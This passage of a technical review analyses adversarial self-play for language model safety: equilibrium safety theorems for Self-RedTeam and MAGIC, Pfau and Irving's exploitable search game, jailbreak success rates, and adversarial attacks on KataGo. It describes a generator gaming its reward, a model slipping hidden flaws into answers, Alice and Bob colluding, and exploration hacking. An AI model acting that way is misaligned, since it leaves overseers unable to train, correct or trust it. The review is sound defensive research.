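R-Zero improved on both starting models, so training on self-agreed labels can help even without a filter. But R-Few did better, and its questions kept a steady length and variety during training. For the larger model, R-Few matched a system trained on all of the human data while using only 5% of it.

The human examples guided the challenger's questions and also gave the solver reliable answers to learn from. The comparison doesn't show how much each role contributed, because Yu and colleagues report no run that trained a solver on the same few thousand examples without self-play. Removing the challenger's training lowered scores by 3.0 points on mathematics and 1.5 on general reasoning, so learning to write questions helped. The evaluation also used external judges, with GPT-4o marking the mathematics answers.

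In *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a generator writes claims that a source document doesn't support, and a detector has to detect them, so the detector's answer is itself a judgement. Both start from the same model but have separate weights, and each stays frozen while the other trains. The generator's reward rises with the detector's failure rate, provided that the detector succeeds at least once in ten attempts.

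The generator can exploit this reward by writing a faithful answer. The detector will rightly find nothing wrong, and the scoring counts that as a missed hallucination. To prevent this, the full method rewards a claim only if it omits the known correct answer to the question or names something that appears in neither the question nor the document. It also penalises refusals and empty answers. When Yang and colleagues removed these checks, the generator's average reward rose to 1.0, but none of the ten responses they inspected by hand was a real hallucination, compared with nine out of ten with the checks in place.

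With those safeguards, continued self-play improved a detector with 7 billion weights over three rounds. Its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed hallucinations and false alarms, rose from 70.1 to 74.3, close to GPT-4o's 74.5. In a separate test with a smaller model, one round of training with a frozen generator raised the detector's score from 82.5 to 83.3, but a second round lowered it to 73.6. When the generator kept learning, the score rose to 83.8 and then 84.4. Human labels trained the first detector, and the generator's reward used answers from a human-made question set to identify false claims, although Yang and colleagues describe the roles as improving "without external supervision".

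## What would an equilibrium guarantee about safety, and how can it be tested?

Training an attacker against a defender is supposed to produce a defender that withstands any attack, including those that didn't come up in training. Two short theorems give the conditions under which an equilibrium would provide this. A developer who can't prove that training reached an equilibrium can still look for evidence that it didn't, by training new opponents against the finished model.

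### The safety theorem

Liu and colleagues, who built Self-RedTeam, consider a game in which the attacker sends one prompt, the defender answers and a judge scores the answer between −1 and 1. A harmful answer scores −1, a refusal scores 0 and other safe answers score 0 or more. The defender maximizes the score and the attacker minimizes it.

Let V be the defender's average score at a Nash equilibrium, and let s(y) be its expected score on a particular prompt y. Their proof comes down to two possible changes of strategy:

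1. The defender could refuse everything and score 0. At equilibrium it can't gain by switching, so V ≥ 0.
2. The attacker could send y every time. It can't gain by switching either, so s(y) ≥ V.

Together these give s(y) ≥ 0 for every prompt, including prompts that the attacker never sends. The argument holds only if training has reached an equilibrium, the attacker can choose any prompt, the rewards are exactly opposed, and the judge's scores track real safety. It covers only a single exchange, not a conversation.

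The guarantee concerns the average over the defender's possible answers, so some of them may still be harmful. If safe answers to a prompt score at most m, the defender can give harmful answers up to m/(1 + m) of the time and still average at least 0. This limit is zero when refusing is the only safe option and one half when a helpful answer can score 1.

For example, suppose the attacker always sends a request that the defender can only refuse, so V = 0. The defender would answer some other prompt excellently half the time and harmfully the other half. Switching to that prompt would not improve the attacker's payoff, and the harmful answers don't lower the defender's payoff because the attacker never sends the prompt. The two strategies are therefore an equilibrium, but a user who sends the second prompt gets a harmful answer half the time.

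### Does every answer have to be safe?

Wen and colleagues, who built MAGIC, rule out such cases with a stricter condition called subgame perfection. It requires the defender to respond as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If each prompt has a refusal or other safe reply that scores at least 0, then every answer the defender gives scores at least 0. If it sometimes gave an answer that scored below 0, it could raise its expected score by giving the safe reply instead.

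This proof doesn't use the attacker. It shows that a defender with the best possible answer to every prompt is safe, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Wen and colleagues accept that an exact equilibrium is generally intractable for language models, and their training only approximates one. A model that chooses tokens by softmax also gives every possible answer a nonzero probability, so it can't meet the condition exactly if any answer is harmful.

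With Self-RedTeam's actual game rewards, an ordinary Nash equilibrium is enough. The defender earns one fixed amount for a harmless answer and another for refusing exactly when a classifier labels the prompt harmful. If every prompt has some answer that earns both, the defender can guarantee the maximum reward, so V equals that maximum. Step 2 then requires the defender to earn the maximum on every prompt, which rules out even occasional harmful answers.

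### Side rewards and the drift penalty

Self-RedTeam also rewards both roles for following a format and rewards the attacker for preserving the intent of the seed request. In an appendix on the theorem's scope, Liu and colleagues treat these side rewards as limits on the allowed strategies. The attacker must remain able to produce harmless prompts, and the defender must not refuse them. They conclude that the theorem applies "verbatim" to this restricted game.

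The limits exclude both changes of strategy in the proof, because a defender that refuses everything refuses harmless prompts, and an attacker that always sends one harmful prompt never produces a harmless one. The proof can be repaired if the defender refuses only the harmful prompts and answers the others safely, and the attacker substitutes y only for prompts of the same kind as y, harmful or harmless. That substitution does not reduce the attacker's reward for preserving intent, which depends only on whether the prompt and its seed are of the same kind.

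The penalty for drifting from the starting model is a bigger problem, and the appendix doesn't discuss it. Let ρ(y) be the probability that the starting model, playing the attacker, writes y. An attacker who always sends y pays a penalty of β ln(1/ρ(y)), so step 2 weakens to

s(y) ≥ V − β ln(1/ρ(y))

Self-RedTeam sets β, the weight on the drift penalty, to 0.01. If an attack has 100 tokens with an average probability of 1 in 2 under the starting model, the penalty is 0.69 on the theorem's scale. If the average is 1 in 20, the penalty is 3.0, which is more than the whole range of scores, so the theorem guarantees nothing for that attack. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the prompts that the starting model is least likely to write. MAGIC has no drift penalty.

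### Near an equilibrium

Real training at best gets close to an equilibrium. Suppose the defender could gain at most a by switching strategies and the attacker at most b, so the duality gap is at most g = a + b. Step 1 becomes V ≥ −a and step 2 becomes s(y) ≥ V − b, which gives

s(y) ≥ −g for every prompt y

With a gap of 0.05, a prompt whose only safe answer is a refusal gets a harmful answer at most 5% of the time. A user who can retry 20 times might still get one with a probability of 64%.

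The duality gap depends on the best possible attack, which training may never have tried. Suppose a certain prompt always draws a harmful answer, but the attacker writes it once in a million attempts. Under softmax, the attacker's gradient towards that prompt is about a millionth of what the attacker could gain by using it. If the players otherwise do well against each other, both gradients are close to zero and the players are near a first-order equilibrium, even though the duality gap is at least 1. Self-RedTeam trains for 200 steps of 128 prompts and passes half of the prompts through the attacker, which makes about 12,800 attacks. The chance that this attack appears at least once among them is 1.3%.

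Liu and colleagues are somewhat reassured because the defender's rate of harmless answers against its training attacker settles near 100%. But AutoDAN, an automated attack that wasn't part of training, still succeeded 34% of the time against their trained 7-billion-parameter model, down from 56% before training.

### Safe according to whom?

The theorem bounds the judge's score. If the judge never overrates an answer by more than ε, the true expected score on any prompt is at least −g − ε. A low average error doesn't establish ε, because ε must hold for every answer. The same is true when two judges disagree.

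Published results depend on the judge. Liu and colleagues used WildGuard as the judge and found that adversarial prompts from the WildGuardTest benchmark succeeded against the 7-billion-parameter model 17.9% of the time. Wen and colleagues tested a released Self-RedTeam model of the same size with Qwen3Guard as the judge, counted "controversial" answers as harmful, and got 25.5%.

If the model judges itself, an equilibrium guarantees only that it rates its own answers as safe. A model that rated every answer 1 would satisfy the theorem whatever it wrote.

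### A game against hidden aims

Sometimes no judge can identify the harmful answer, because several answers score equally well and only some of them serve a hidden aim. A model asked for research advice might give sound suggestions but consistently leave out a problem that the researchers have missed. Pfau and Irving (2025), in *Unexploitable search*, call this the exploitable search problem. They are concerned with tasks where one bad answer isn't catastrophic but a coordinated series of them could be. Their proposal, developed at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is a zero-sum game:

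1. Bob secretly picks a classifier that labels some answers to the task as evil.
2. Alice, who doesn't know the classifier, writes an answer.
3. If the classifier doesn't flag it, Alice wins.
4. If the classifier does flag it, Bob wins only if he can produce an answer with a similar score that it doesn't flag. He can see Alice's answer while he writes.

Suppose N answers are equally good. Bob's best strategy is to flag all but one, chosen at random, and Alice's is to pick uniformly among all N. With four answers, she wins 25% of the time. If she gave one answer 40% of the time and the other three 20% each, Bob could leave one of the less common answers unflagged, and she would win only 20% of the time. Favouring answers that serve a hidden aim therefore lowers her reward, even though Bob doesn't know the aim.

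Pfau and Irving get from randomness to safety by assuming that every bad answer has a good one nearby with a similar score, such as the same program with a hidden flaw removed. They conclude that at least half of Alice's answers at equilibrium are good. That conclusion also requires different bad answers to have different good partners. If one clean program has nine flawed versions, the assumption holds, but choosing uniformly among the ten gives the clean program only 10% of the time.

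### Short prompts as classifiers

The equilibrium is the policy that ordinary training would reach by rewarding randomness as strongly as possible among high-scoring answers. Pfau and Irving expect finding that policy to be intractable in most cases. A partly trained model could also earn a reward for randomness by varying the variable names in its code, which does not improve safety. Another standard method requires an answer whose random k-bit hash is zero, but finding one takes about 2ᵏ attempts, and k might have to be in the thousands.

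The game allows a smaller set of classifiers. In one version, Bob writes a short prompt, and an answer counts as evil if a language model gives it a lower probability with that prompt than without it. For example, if the prompt describes code that checks all its inputs, code that doesn't might count as evil. No short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming of variables, so Bob can't use differences of that kind to classify answers.

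This could make learning much faster, because the number of rounds that Hedge's regret bound requires grows in proportion to the length of the text. If ten-token prompts could describe every property that matters in a 1,000-token answer, Bob would need about a hundredth as many rounds as with 1,000-token classifiers.

Pfau and Irving suggest measuring the probabilities with a base model. If that model is frozen, each prompt always flags the same answers and the payoffs stay fixed. If the probabilities came from the weights being trained, every update to Alice could change which answers Bob's prompts flag.

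### Would Alice be bad half the time?

A commenter on the proposal objected that a set of classifiers able to flag evil answers would also contain classifiers that flag good ones. Suppose Alice can write either flawed code or clean code, and Bob can flag either. The game is then matching pennies, and at equilibrium Alice writes flawed code half the time. Even an Alice who would otherwise always write clean code is pushed to write flawed code half the time, because Bob can beat her by flagging clean code.

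The proposal's defenders replied that Bob has better options. Most short prompts pick out features unrelated to safety, such as whether an answer draws on a particular paper, and Bob prefers classifiers that flag most answers. If Alice is benign, he will mostly choose harmless features that her answers lack. The defenders also argued that good answers far outnumber bad ones among high-scoring answers, so an Alice who always gives good answers is already close to the equilibrium.

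But according to the same reply, keeping the total probability of harm low requires a very strong assumption about the classifiers, which probably doesn't hold for hidden flaws in code. The reply's weaker aim is to stop Alice from choosing flaws that all serve the same purpose. If a plan needs ten particular flaws in ten separate answers, and each appears independently half the time, the plan succeeds once in 1,024 attempts. But a plan that needs only one flaw succeeds half the time, so the game offers little protection when a single failure is serious.

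Pfau and Irving also worry that Alice and Bob might collude if they share misaligned goals. Bob could avoid the classifiers that expose the flaws Alice prefers, even though choosing them would earn him more reward, and training can't reinforce a choice he never makes. This is a form of exploration hacking, in which a model holds back its best answers so that training won't change its behaviour. If one set of weights plays both roles, we should expect Alice and Bob to share goals.

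UK AISI's research agenda *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* includes among its open questions a protocol for testing solutions to the search problem. One commenter on the original post, defending the proposal, suggested training a model to imitate code with security flaws, then training it on the game and checking whether the flaws become as rare as they were before the imitation training.

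### Training a fresh opponent

To test for exploration hacking, the agenda suggests freezing one player's policy and training the other further. If the frozen player's reward doesn't fall much, UK AISI counts that as evidence that it wasn't holding back.

The same procedure gives a lower bound on exploitability. The developer freezes a policy, trains a new opponent against it and compares the opponent's payoff with the value of the game. The result is a lower bound because the best possible opponent does at least as well as the trained one. Suppose the frozen policy in the three-answer game always plays a. An opponent that learns to play c wins 60% of the time, which shows that exploitability is at least 0.10. An opponent that settles on b wins only 10% of the time, so the test fails to detect that the policy is exploitable.

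The value of a game between an attacker and a defender is usually unknown, but the developer can still bound the duality gap by training a new opponent against a frozen copy of each side. If the new attacker lowers the frozen defender's score to −0.2 and the new defender scores 0.3 against the frozen attacker, the gap is at least 0.5. If the developer trains several opponents and picks the best, that opponent should be tested on new games, because the score that got it picked would overstate the bound.

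### The attacks on KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022) did this to KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing itself. It can search ahead before each move, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. The team estimates that KataGo is superhuman at 128 visits or more.

The team trained each adversary only on games against frozen versions of KataGo, starting with early ones and moving to stronger ones. During its search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

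The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The rule barely affected its strength, and the first adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. But when the team repeated the attack on the patched program, a second adversary exploited a different weakness. It got KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones and then fail to protect it.

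| KataGo version | Search per move | Second adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patched | None | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 visits | 95.7% |
| Original | None | 100% |
| Original | 4,096 visits | 97.3% |
| Original | 10 million visits | 72% |

If the players share the colours evenly, the value of the game is a 50% win rate. An adversary that wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo therefore puts KataGo's exploitability at 0.47 or more, out of a possible 0.5. Both adversaries lose to human amateurs, so they didn't beat KataGo by being better at Go overall. Human experts learned the second attack and used it, without a computer's help, to beat superhuman programs.

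Wang and colleagues cite Timbers and colleagues, who used a similar method against a copy of AlphaZero, another self-taught program. Their opponent won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits, so the weakness isn't confined to KataGo's code.

Go fits the theorems' assumptions better than language-model training does. The rules of Go decide the winner, the payoffs are exactly opposed and never change, and both players have the same task. Conflicting roles and biased judges therefore can't explain KataGo's weakness. The more likely causes are the limits of training a network and the narrow range of opponents in self-play.

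### Exact exploitability in 7,000 runs

Smaller games allow exact measurement. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2026) introduces programs that compute exploitability in about 30 to 90 seconds for five games: a version of liar's dice, and four versions of noughts and crosses or the board game Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 and 27 million situations that a player can tell apart. Exploitability here is half the duality gap.

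The study compared seven algorithms in 7,000 training runs. Three were based on methods with convergence proofs for exact updates: fictitious play, double oracle (which repeatedly adds best responses to a pool of strategies) and counterfactual regret minimisation (which reduces regret separately in each situation). Three others were general-purpose policy gradient methods, which are forms of regularised self-play, and included magnetic mirror descent and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

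The policy gradient methods had the lowest exploitability overall and performed about as well as each other. None of the algorithms based on the three classical methods outperformed them, so a convergence proof for exact updates was a poor guide to which method would work best with a neural network. Settings also mattered, and the team started the policy gradient methods with a stronger push towards randomness than is usual in single-player problems.

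Rudolph and colleagues caution that they tested only one algorithm from each classical family, on five games, four of them very similar, and stopped every run after 10 million steps. In one version of Hex, several settings of the double oracle method found an exact equilibrium from some random starts but not others, so the result of testing one run may not apply to another.

They also warn against ranking policies by their results against each other. In the three-answer game, a policy that always plays c wins 60% of the time against one that always plays a. But the best opponent wins 70% of the time against c and only 60% against a, so c is twice as exploitable, measured by how far the opponent's win rate exceeds 50%. A benchmark of fixed attacks on a language model has the same weakness, since it tests the defender against only a few chosen opponents.

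### Opponents from the same weights

The best response to a language model can't be computed exactly, so the result depends on how good the trained opponent is. KataGo's networks trained through self-play for more than 15,000 GPU-days without learning to protect ring-shaped groups. Wang and colleagues expect self-play to find and fix weaknesses that are easy to discover. The remaining weaknesses are those that an opponent with the same habits seldom tests.

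The researchers started their adversaries from random weights, partly because the rules of the test gave them no access to KataGo's weights. They also expected a random start to encourage exploration, whereas an adversary that began as a copy of KataGo might just become a stronger Go player. An attacker on a language model can't realistically start from random weights, since it would have to learn to write first. A developer could instead start the attacker from a model in a different family.

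A copy of the defender may also refuse to write attacks, as standard Llama models often did in the AdvGame and MAGIC experiments. A refusal does not show whether the attack would have worked.

Testing a defender against opponents from its own training run can also make it look finished too soon. Wen and colleagues played attackers and defenders from different stages of MAGIC's training against each other on 320 HarmBench requests, and concluded that the game was gradually reaching an equilibrium. They also attacked a finished defender with methods from outside the run. The table gives the percentage of HarmBench attacks that succeeded against models based on Qwen2.5-7B, as judged by GPT-4o.

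| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 25.6 | 19.4 | 13.4 |
| GCG | 43.9 | 22.5 | 11.3 |
| PAIR | 44.4 | 31.9 | 25.3 |
| TAP | 63.8 | 40.0 | 35.6 |
| AutoDAN-turbo | 75.0 | 66.9 | 54.7 |

Training helped against every attack, but AutoDAN-turbo still succeeded more than half the time. If the defender had been at the equilibrium in the theorem, with a judge that agreed with GPT-4o, every attack's success rate against it would have been close to zero. The stable results during training showed only that the attackers used in training had stopped finding new weaknesses. In multi-turn conversations, which the theorem doesn't cover, the X-Teaming method succeeded on 85.4% of requests against MAGIC's defender and 94.9% against the original model.

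A fresh opponent also needs a judge that doesn't share the defender's weights. If the defender judges its own answers and mistakes a harmful one for a safe one, an attacker gets no reward for eliciting it. Training then steers even a well-chosen attacker away from the flaw, so the measured exploitability stays low.
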